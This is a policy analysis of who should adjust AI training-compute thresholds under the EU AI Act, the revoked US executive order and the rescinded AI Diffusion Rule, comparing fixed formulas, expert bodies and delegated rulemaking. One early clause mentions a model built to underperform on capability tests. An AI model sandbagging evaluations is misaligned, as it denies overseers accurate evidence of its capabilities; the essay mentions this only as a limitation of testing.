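# Who adjusts AI compute thresholds: fixed formulas, expert bodies or delegated rulemaking

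## What is a compute threshold, and why does the number go out of date?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or an executive order, above which legal consequences apply to an AI model. It counts the computation used in training, when a developer runs a model over a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Two thresholds are much better known than the rest. Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a general-purpose model is legally presumed to have "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting duties for models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

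Training runs keep growing and training methods keep improving, so a threshold that covers a handful of models one year may cover dozens a few years later, or miss the ones that matter. Someone then has to change it, and laws differ widely on who does.

### How to count the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which would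 perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips at full speed, and many more in practice, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data.

There are two standard ways to arrive at the total, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out both. One multiplies facts about the hardware:

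C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × duration × share of peak speed achieved

That last share usually lies between 20% and 60% for language models. The other method needs only the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters active in each pass and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of text the model processes. The six comes from adding two operations per parameter to run a token forward through the model and about four to work backward and compute the corrections. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. The two methods typically agree within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

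Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate 6ND before training starts, so duties can apply before the model exists. A cloud company can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. Training compute also rises with cost. Heim and Koessler estimate chip rental at about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, which puts such runs well beyond most universities and small firms. These estimates assume a rental price they call rather optimistic and exclude staff and failed experiments. Training compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text, and better prediction tends to bring better performance on other tasks. Capability tests measure lawmakers' concerns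 more directly, but nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a developer can choose flattering tests or build a model that underperforms on them.

### Triggers and caps

Most existing thresholds are triggers, meaning that duties begin above them. In the EU, the provider of a model above 10^25 must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Executive Order 14110 imposed lighter duties: companies had to tell the government about training above 10^26 and report how they protected the finished model and what their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) had found.

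Unlike a trigger, a compute cap makes training above it illegal or subject to permission. Neither of those two instruments contains a cap, but proposals exist. Pistillo and colleagues cite one by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who in 2023 suggested a moratorium starting at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also uses compute to set the line for a pause, on the ground that capability tests can't detect failure modes nobody has thought of. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too indirect a measure of risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Misplacing a cap has very different consequences from misplacing a trigger. A misplaced trigger wastes some testing or leaves a model without scrutiny it should have had, while a misplaced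 cap stops a harmless project or lets a dangerous one proceed with what looks like official approval.

### Is compute the right thing to measure?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another figure. Small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so it is hard to tell whether a threshold is set correctly. She would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index that combines several measures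 of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers that draws on her essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds over static ones.

The examples of small models beating big ones are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem. They compare parameter counts, but parameters are only one factor in 6ND, so a small model trained on far more text may have used a lot of compute. They also tend to compare a newer model with an older one, which shows that methods improve. That is a reason to revisit a threshold, but not obviously to give it up.

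Heim and Koessler concede that the correlations between training compute and prediction error, prediction error and capability, and capability and risk are all loose. They conclude that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, which then determines the safety measures the developer has to take. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that, whatever small models can do, the frontier language models (the most advanced at a given time) have consistently been the ones with the most training compute. This seems right as a defence of triggers, since a filter can be wrong about individual models and still be worth having. But the threshold has to be set at roughly the right level, and several trends keep changing what that level is.

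### What makes the number go stale

Training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. The 90% interval for growth since 2020 is four- to sixfold a year. At fivefold a year, frontier models would reach a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest existing training run in about 17 months.

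The American threshold followed a similar course. Heim and Koessler noted in July 2024 that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10^26, or five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one. A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers behind the frontier catch up. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

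Fivefold annual growth may not last. Longer training runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI estimates that their duration has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027 (interval: 2025 to 2029). Overall growth could then slow unless developers make up the difference with more chips, so a growth rate written into a rule could turn out to be wrong.

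A threshold also goes out of date as algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that better designs and training techniques reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. A few years after a model is trained with 10^26 FLOP, an equally capable one can need far less and fall below the threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects progress in hardware and software to erode many forms of compute governance over time. Growth in efficiency is much harder to measure than growth in compute. Erben and colleagues believe that compute is still growing faster than efficiency, but they call the measurement uncertainty high. The experiments needed to measure efficiency at frontier scale are prohibitively expensive, and breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly.

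Heim and Koessler advise regulators against switching to "effective compute" for now, though it would address this problem by adding the gains from better methods to the raw count. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use, and nobody can calculate effective compute until training is over. Raw FLOP can be estimated beforehand, which is one of the main reasons to use it. Thresholds therefore still use the raw count, and somebody has to correct them by hand or by formula.

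The remaining trend weakens the measure itself. Developers now do a growing share of the work after pre-training, the big initial run over general data. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually took only about 1% of the compute of pre-training. On that basis they recommended counting pre-training alone, although a recital of the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues later cited an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used about 20% of its compute budget for the R1 model on post-training, which somewhat weakens the case for counting pre-training alone.

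Computation at the time of use, called inference, raises a harder problem. A model can do better by trying a question many times or reasoning at length before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold might therefore match models above it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but might need only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference during use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also notes that the gains level off, and that a model of GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. Still, changing the training threshold doesn't solve the problem, and a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Ansari keeps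 training compute as a pre-screen and looks for separate controls on deployment. How the threshold is updated still matters, but a little less, because even a perfectly maintained number will miss some capable systems.

### Which way should the number move?

It depends on what the threshold is for, and laws are not always clear about that.

If a threshold is meant to catch the few most advanced models in the world, because nobody has seen their abilities before, it has to rise as fast as the frontier does. If it is meant to catch every model able to do a particular dangerous thing, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, it has to fall, because building such a model takes less compute each year. Thresholds for the two purposes can start at the same number and diverge almost immediately. The table starts both at 10^25, uses Epoch AI's fivefold growth for the frontier, and assumes,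 for illustration, that efficiency triples every year.

| Years elapsed | Threshold that keeps pace with the frontier | Threshold that tracks a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After two years the columns differ by a factor of 225. Assuming a smaller gain in efficiency would narrow the gap, but the columns would still move in opposite directions.

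Heim and Koessler make the fullest argument that updates may have to go either way. Efficiency is their main reason for lowering a threshold, but they treat it as setting only the fastest pace at which the number might need to fall, because the risk from a given capability can shrink. Defenders may get more out of AI than attackers do, for instance in computer security. There may be fewer people able and willing to misuse a model, or institutions may get better at coping with attacks and failures. Any of these changes would justify a slower reduction, no reduction or an increase. The same factors can also raise the risk, for example if the number of capable attackers grows. Regulators also chose the present numbers out of caution, without firm evidence that models of that size were dangerous, so the threshold should rise if those models turn out to be safe.

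Efficiency gains can even be a reason to raise the threshold. As methods improve, more start-ups and academic groups can build models that count as capable, so a falling threshold would impose duties on them and give the regulator more filings to review. Heim and Koessler call this a possible regulatory dilemma. Cheaper chips create a simpler version of the problem. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. This doesn't change the risk of a model at a given amount of compute, but it lets more developers afford to cross the threshold. A regulator who raises the threshold to spare them should recognize that this means accepting more risk in exchange for less paperwork.

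Erben and colleagues firmly favor using compute to identify the frontier, meaning the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would lower a threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number would also cover many older systems that nobody is worried about. They suggest that a regulator forced to lower it might need to add a condition about when a model was developed. Heim co-wrote both this study and Pistillo and colleagues' article, so the agreement among the three is less independent than it looks.

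The AI Act is ambiguous about whether its threshold should rise or fall over time. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a moving target and so a reason to raise the number. But the Act also lists "algorithmic improvements" as a ground for amendment, and these are a reason to lower the number if the aim is to capture a fixed level of capability. Whoever can update the threshold therefore has to decide whether it is meant to track the most advanced models or a fixed level of capability.

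### Who could change it, and how to judge the options

There are four basic arrangements for adjusting a threshold. A fixed formula changes it by date or by some measured quantity, without a new decision. For example, a frontier-relative threshold could always be a tenth of the largest known training run. An expert body, which is a standing group with technical knowledge, can advise on the number, raise alerts or set the number itself. In delegated rulemaking, an executive authority changes the number under a power granted by the legislature or a head of government. The AI Act gave such a power to the European Commission, and Executive Order 14110 gave one to the Secretary of Commerce. Finally, the legislature can keep the power and change the number by amending the law. These arrangements are easy to combine, and Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to correct even a threshold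 that moves by formula.

Three tests help to compare them. The first, predictability, is whether a developer who commits money to a training run can tell which threshold will apply when the run ends. According to Erben and colleagues, developers plan infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, which typically takes another 2 to 6 months. The developer therefore needs to know the threshold 5 to 18 months ahead. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, it will increase by a factor of roughly 2 to 11 over that period.

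Speed is the time from a change in the technology to a new threshold with legal force. If a procedure takes a year, frontier training compute will have grown fivefold in that time. Pistillo and colleagues warn that slow updates have in the past made legal definitions of new technologies useless or even counterproductive. When an official has discretion, speed and predictability conflict, because an official who can act quickly can also act unexpectedly. A formula can in principle offer both, as long as the trend it is based on holds.

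Resistance to capture is the hardest to measure. Capture occurs when a public decision comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, or of one group among them. With a compute threshold, the pressure can come from more than one side. A developer just above the threshold gains if it rises, while a large company that already meets the duties may be content for it to stay low and cover smaller rivals. Companies also hold much of the evidence about frontier training, and Erben and colleagues warn that the leading ones could time their disclosures to influence where the threshold is set.

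## What would a fixed formula look like, and which way would it move the number?

Lawmakers who don't want to keep revising a compute threshold can write future changes into the law. The four main ways to do this need different data, and they don't all move the threshold in the same direction.

| Formula | Equation | Data it needs | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated schedule | T(t) = T0 × g^t | The calendar, once lawmakers have chosen g | Up if g is above 1, down if below |
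| Efficiency index | T(t) = T0 / E(t) | Regular measurements of how much compute a given capability needs | Down |
| Frontier-relative threshold | T = C_max / 10^k | The compute of the largest known training run | Up, or level |
| Peg to open models | T = max(T0, N_open) | Test results for the best openly available model, and the compute needed to match it | Up from a floor, sometimes back towards it |

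T is the threshold throughout, and T0 is its starting value.

In a dated schedule, g is the yearly growth factor and t is the number of years elapsed. This is the most predictable formula because anyone can calculate the threshold for any future date. Its weakness is that lawmakers choose g once, from trends that may not last. Schedules based on fourfold and sixfold annual growth, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval, differ by a factor of 7.6 after five years.

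A schedule also has to specify which date counts. At fivefold annual growth, the threshold rises by about 14% a month. If the law applies the threshold in force on the release date, a developer whose model is at twice the current threshold can escape the duties by delaying release for a little over five months. Using the date training starts removes the incentive to delay release, and the developer knows whether the duties apply before it spends money on training.

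In an efficiency index, E(t) is the compute a given capability needed at the start divided by the compute it needs at time t. If methods have become three times as efficient, E is 3 and the threshold falls to a third of its original level. Somebody has to choose the capability and the tests for it, and repeat the measurement every year. How well this works depends partly on how efficiency improves, and the literature isn't consistent about that. Heim and Koessler describe an incremental progression of techniques, which a yearly index could follow easily. In a later study, Heim, Erben and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come suddenly. The threshold would then stay too high until the next measurement and drop sharply, and developers who had planned to stay below it would find themselves above it.

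A frontier-relative threshold depends on C_max, the compute of the largest known training run, and k, the chosen number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between that run and the threshold. With k = 1, the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. In 2023 the largest run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. For Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26, it would be 5 × 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was a fifth of Gemini Ultra's compute (k = 0.7). Had the EU fixed that ratio instead of the number, its threshold would by July 2025 have reached 10^26, which is a fifth of Grok 4's compute and the same as the American figure.

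### The peg to open models, and the US rule that used it

The US government has written the fourth kind of formula into a regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Applications faced a presumption of denial for most destinations, with an exception for a list of close partners that met security conditions. The threshold triggered a licensing requirement but did not limit training.

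The rule did not control open-weight models, and it used them to limit the control on closed ones. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a note to the new control entry excluded any model trained with fewer than N_open operations, the number needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced open-weight one. Capability was to be compared using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The threshold for control was therefore the higher of 10^26 operations and N_open. The reasoning was that a hostile government or terrorist group could download the best open model, so it would have no reason to steal a weaker closed one.

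When the rule came out, the Bureau knew of no open-weight model above 10^26, so the peg probably had no immediate effect, but it would have started to matter as open models improved. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's commentary on the rule, describes the exclusion as letting the threshold rise with published models. That is the main direction, but N_open can also fall. Better methods reduce the compute needed to match a given open model, so if nobody published a stronger one, the threshold would gradually fall back to its floor of 10^26.

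This test would have been awkward to apply, because N_open is the compute needed to match the open model, not the compute its developer used. The amount needed depends on whose methods are assumed. The Bureau believed that closed developers had proprietary techniques that got more capability out of the same computation. A closed developer might therefore have needed much less compute than the open developer used, and an outside official couldn't easily have estimated how much less.

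The Bureau's explanation also describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", as determined by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. This test can give a different result from the one based on operations. If a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model weaker than the best open one, and a competent team could match the open model with 2 × 10^26, the developer's model would qualify for the exclusion under the capability test but not under the operations test. An exporter could classify its own model with the help of official guidance or a technical opinion, or ask the Bureau to do it. Applying the formula would therefore have required a good deal of expert judgment, even though it looks automatic on paper.

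According to the Bureau, a closed model built by retraining an open one also stayed outside the control if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, another law firm's summary, gives the absolute figure as 2.5 × 10^25. Without such a limit, a developer could have started from published weights, added a very large training run and claimed the exemption.

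The peg was never tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as defunct.

### One starting point, three answers

Which formula lawmakers choose matters far more than its details. Suppose they set a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023, when the EU institutions reached agreement on the AI Act, and let a formula adjust it for 2.67 years, until August 2026. The growth rate below is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier training runs. The two efficiency rates are assumptions, and the true rate could fall outside the range between them.

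| What the formula follows | Calculation | Threshold in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier growth of 5x a year | 10^25 × 5^2.67 | about 7 × 10^26 |
| Efficiency gains of 3x a year | 10^25 / 3^2.67 | about 5 × 10^23 |
| Efficiency gains of 6x a year | 10^25 / 6^2.67 | about 8 × 10^22 |

The growth schedule ends up about 1,400 times higher than the slower efficiency index and almost 9,000 times higher than the faster one.

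The highest result is above Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the frontier had kept growing fivefold a year from Gemini Ultra, somebody would have trained a model with about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP by August 2026, and the schedule would cover it and several others. If growth had slowed sharply after Grok 4, the schedule would cover no models. Outsiders have trouble telling which has happened when developers don't publish their compute.

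The low results have the opposite problem. Epoch AI's database of notable models, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses, includes 19 models above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23 by the end of 2023. A threshold of 5 × 10^23 would therefore cover at least 19 models that are more than two years old, plus most of what serious developers have trained since. A threshold of 8 × 10^22 would also cover GPT-3, from 2020. A legislature may still want this if it believes that some dangerous ability starts at that level of capability, but a regulator would then need a way to deal with hundreds of models, most of them unremarkable.

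Each of these numbers suits a different purpose. Lawmakers who write a formula must decide, when they draft the law, whether it will follow the frontier or a fixed level of capability. An official with discretion can put off this choice or change it from year to year.

I think of the static threshold as the undecided case because the geometric midpoint between 7 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^23 is about 2 × 10^25, close to the example's starting value.

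Some good reasons for moving a threshold don't fit into any of these equations. Nobody publishes a yearly figure for the threat from malicious actors or the strength of institutions, both of which Heim and Koessler want regulators to weigh. A law that uses a formula has to either leave these factors out or let somebody override the result.

### How many models would each kind of threshold cover?

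The best evidence on this is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It forecasts the number of models above fixed thresholds, and the number within a given distance of the largest model, through 2028.

Their method starts from the total compute the world will use for AI. They had two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4x from one source and 6.3x from historical data. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they admit is subjective, and arrived at 4.1x. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of the total to training released models, and for 2027 and 2028, 30%. They divided this among models of different sizes using data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much of the total compute. They assumed that the year's largest model takes between 5% and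 50% of all training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values and reported the median and the 90% interval.

Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above a fixed threshold to grow by a larger amount each year, reaching 103 to 306 above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81) by the end of 2028. If the threshold is tied to the largest model instead, the median number of new models above it each year hardly changes. That median is about 7 for models within half an order of magnitude of the largest (at least roughly a third of its compute), 15 within one order of magnitude, and 21 or 22 within one and a half. The intervals are wide. For example, the 2028 interval for one order of magnitude is 7 to 35 models.

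The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first is a running total and the second counts only new models. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives a fairer comparison. By that rough measure, the 10^25 threshold would cover about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the frontier-relative threshold with k = 1 would cover 15 every year. That difference is still large for an agency that has to hire people to read the filings. Setting k = 1 also happens to yield about as many models a year as the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on.

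Kumar and Manning checked their forecast against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence, but the model was built on data from the same years, so it is a weaker test than it sounds. The forecast for the end of 2024 is more encouraging. It predicted 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI's data had 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10^25, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007, while Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026 is 51 to 119. Kumar and Manning's database leaves out models that never became notable, so their medians are probably too low. However, the law won't apply to every model they count, since some developers, for example, will release their models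 only in China.

The stability of the frontier-relative counts follows largely from the assumptions. If models near the frontier always receive about 90% of training compute, and the largest model's share of the total always comes from the same range, there is no reason for the number of models near the frontier to grow. The historical counts vary more. The database has 7 models within one order of magnitude of the largest model for 2020, 19 for 2021, 16 for 2022 and 11 for 2023. The lack of an upward trend supports the main finding, but a regulator that staffed its office for 7 models would have faced almost three times as many a year later.

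### What goes wrong with a line tied to the frontier

The frontier didn't advance in 2024. The largest model released that year in Kumar and Manning's data was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Gemini Ultra had used the year before. In such a year, the threshold stays level if C_max means the largest run to date, but falls by about a quarter if it means the largest run of the past twelve months. In the second case, some models that were below the threshold in December are above it in January. Other developers also catch up when the largest run stops growing. The model's median estimate for 2024 is 31 AI models within one order of magnitude of the largest, about twice its figure for each of the following years.

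A flagship model trained with less compute isn't necessarily weaker, since better methods or more work after pre-training can make up the difference. Erben and colleagues think the most serious fault of a threshold tied to the largest training run is that it doesn't account for efficiency gains. This criticism is fair if the threshold is meant to track a fixed capability. It has less force if the aim is to identify the leading group, because a leading model that used somewhat less compute than the record will still be above a tenth of it.

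Secrecy causes more trouble because C_max is the largest *known* run, and Erben and colleagues note that developers rarely report training compute or explain how they calculated it. If the largest run is secret, C_max and the threshold are both too low, so the law covers too many models. For a trigger, this is safer than covering too few. But even honest estimates can be off by a factor of two, which would make every developer's threshold wrong by the same factor. Based on Kumar and Manning's medians, doubling or halving the threshold would move roughly five models a year out of or into the law's scope.

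One company can also change the threshold for all the others. Suppose five developers' largest runs are 5 × 10^26, 10^26, 8 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A tenth of the largest is 5 × 10^25, so the fifth developer has no duties. Without the first developer's run, the threshold would be 10^25, and the fifth developer would be well above it, as would the other three, even though its model hadn't changed. This matters in practice because the leader's margin varies so much. In Kumar and Manning's data, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the year's training compute in 2020, while Google's Minerva 540B, the largest model of 2022, accounted for only 15%.

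A developer therefore can't be sure of its status until its rivals have announced their runs. Suppose a company starts a run of 6 × 10^25 when the largest known run is 5 × 10^26. It is above the threshold and prepares to comply. Three months later a rival announces a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26, and the preparations prove unnecessary. Erben and colleagues list this planning uncertainty as a significant limitation of the approach. It seems tolerable for a trigger, because as long as C_max can only rise, a change in the threshold never adds to a developer's duties. Money spent on testing a large model is not entirely wasted either. The uncertainty is much worse if officials can revise C_max downwards, since a company could then acquire duties halfway through training.

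### Repairs

Most of these faults have a remedy, though each remedy gives up some of the formula's simplicity.

A regulator can publish an official estimate of C_max that binds until the next one, so developers don't have to guess which rumors about competitors count. Kumar and Manning sketch a version in which the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. The rule then covers any model trained during the period that is within an order of magnitude of that model or larger. A competitor's announcement during the period has no effect until the next one. Three months is rather short, given that developers plan their infrastructure up to a year before training, but the same design works with a longer period.

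Using the median of several models instead of a single model limits the outlier's effect. In the five-developer example, the median run is 8 × 10^25, and a threshold at a tenth of that, 8 × 10^24, keeps all five in scope. No single company can move the median very far. It is better to count one model per developer, because a company could otherwise shift the result by releasing several variants of the same model. Erben and colleagues suggest a related target of capturing a chosen number of the most compute-intensive models in each assessment period. That fixes the regulator's workload in advance, but it requires reliable compute estimates for models near the cut-off, which get less outside scrutiny than the model trained with the most compute.

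Lawmakers can also limit how far the threshold moves at one time. With a maximum increase of 3x a year, a threshold of 10^25 would rise to 3 × 10^25 in the first year and reach a formula value of 5 × 10^25 in the second. The limit should be at least as high as the frontier's expected annual growth, or the threshold will fall further behind every year. A 3x limit would therefore be too low in the long run if growth stays at 5x a year. It would suit lawmakers who expect growth to slow, or who would rather cover too many models than too few.

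Notice periods are harder to get right. If a new threshold takes effect a year after the measurement, it is already five times too low when it starts to apply. The regulator can correct for this by multiplying the measured value by the growth it expects in the meantime:

T(t + n) = (C_max(t) / 10^k) × g^n

Here n is the notice period in years. Erben and colleagues make a similar calculation for a review every six months, where the regulator should allow for training compute to roughly double. The correction brings back the weakness of the dated schedule, since someone has to choose g, but an error in g now affects the threshold only until the next measurement. Erben and colleagues also propose that regulators publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds, based on growth of four- to fivefold a year. They suggest supplementing any method with a minimum period between changes and an emergency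 procedure for breakthroughs. The emergency procedure is sensible, but it would let officials change the threshold without following the formula.

### Two formulas already at work

Legislatures have used self-adjusting thresholds in other fields for years. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, about 10% of its population. If the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, or from its level at the last adjustment, Article 33 requires the Commission to reset the number to 10% of the population, rounded to whole millions. The Commission must make the change through a delegated act, which amends part of a law under a power that the legislators gave the Commission, but it has no choice about the new number.

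The 5% condition is worth copying because it prevents a series of trivial changes. A compute threshold could work the same way, moving only after the reference value has, say, doubled. Under the Digital Services Act, the condition will rarely be met. The EU had about 447 million inhabitants in 2020, so the population would have to change by some 22 million people, and so far it has changed by much less.

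American merger law uses a formula to update its reporting threshold every year. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the federal antitrust authorities before they complete large mergers. The original law set the minimum transaction size at $15 million, and the figure stayed there for more than two decades while the economy grew. In 2000 Congress raised it to $50 million and required yearly adjustments from 2005 in line with gross national product. The Federal Trade Commission calculates and publishes the new figure without a vote in Congress, and it applies 30 days later. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million.

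Both formulas have a similar purpose to the frontier-relative threshold, which is to keep a law applying to roughly the same part of a growing population or economy, but they use much better data. Public statistical offices measure population and national product, both change by a few percent a year at most in normal times, and no platform or merging company can noticeably affect either. Because these measures change so slowly, 30 days' notice does little harm. Training compute, by contrast, grows severalfold a year, one company can set a new record overnight, and the most widely used figures come from a private research institute whose database, according to Kumar and Manning, runs a few months behind releases.

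A compute threshold can itself supply part of the missing data. In the EU, providers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold, so the Commission could calculate a median from those notifications and publish it without revealing any company's figure. It would still have to estimate the compute used for models not offered in Europe, and check the declarations, because every provider near the threshold would have an interest in the result.

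## How can the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold, and what has it done with the power?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. The Act contains no formula for the threshold. The Commission has held this power since August 2024. The consolidated text of July 2026 still gives the original 10^25, and no later delegated act changing it has been found.

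### A duty without a date

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". This wording is from the Commission's online edition of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. "Shall" makes amendment a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when the duty arises. The Article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for an amendment. It sets no review date and no number of models that would make the threshold out of date.

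The Act's preamble, which explains the law but isn't binding, is more definite. *Recital 111* calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change over time. It says the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, should consult scientists, industry and civil society about changes. It also allows future thresholds to take account of how a developer releases a model and how many people may use it.

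EU legislators can set deadlines for delegated acts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product-safety law. A deadline matters if somebody sues. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled for Sweden that the Commission had broken the law by missing a deadline to adopt delegated acts on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. Without one, a government that sued over the compute threshold would have to prove that a change had become necessary, and EU courts usually give the Commission wide latitude on such technical judgments.

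The phrase "state of the art" also bears on whether the threshold should rise or fall. A European Commission question-and-answer page describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. That description favors raising the threshold as the most advanced models improve, but nothing in Article 51(3) prevents the Commission from lowering it.

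Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can change only the non-essential parts of a law. A new number clearly qualifies, and Article 51(3) also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators. Nobody has tested whether the Commission could replace the number with a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, and the answer is less clear. The Commission could argue that a formula is another way to amend the threshold. Opponents could reply that Parliament and the governments let the Commission choose the number on condition that they could object to each new one, and that a formula would change the threshold without giving them that chance.

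### From draft to legal force

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission drafts a delegated act and consults experts named by each member state, who advise but don't vote. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. Once it adopts the act, it must simultaneously notify the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit.

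Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act enters into force if neither objects, and can do so sooner if both say early that they won't. An objection takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Neither institution can amend the text. A higher threshold therefore needs no vote in its favor, and opponents who want to block it have to organize a majority against it within a few months.

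The table shows how long the procedure takes after the Commission adopts an act and how much frontier training compute would grow in that time at Epoch AI's estimated rate of fivefold a year.

| What Parliament and the Council do | Time after adoption | Growth of frontier compute |
|---|---|---|
| Both waive their objection at once | A few weeks | about 1.1x |
| Neither objects or asks for more time | 3 months | about 1.5x |
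| One extends the period, neither objects | 6 months | about 2.2x |
| One objects | The old number stays | – |

These times exclude the work before adoption, which has no legal minimum or maximum length. The Commission could in theory change the threshold within a couple of months of deciding to, but it could also take years.

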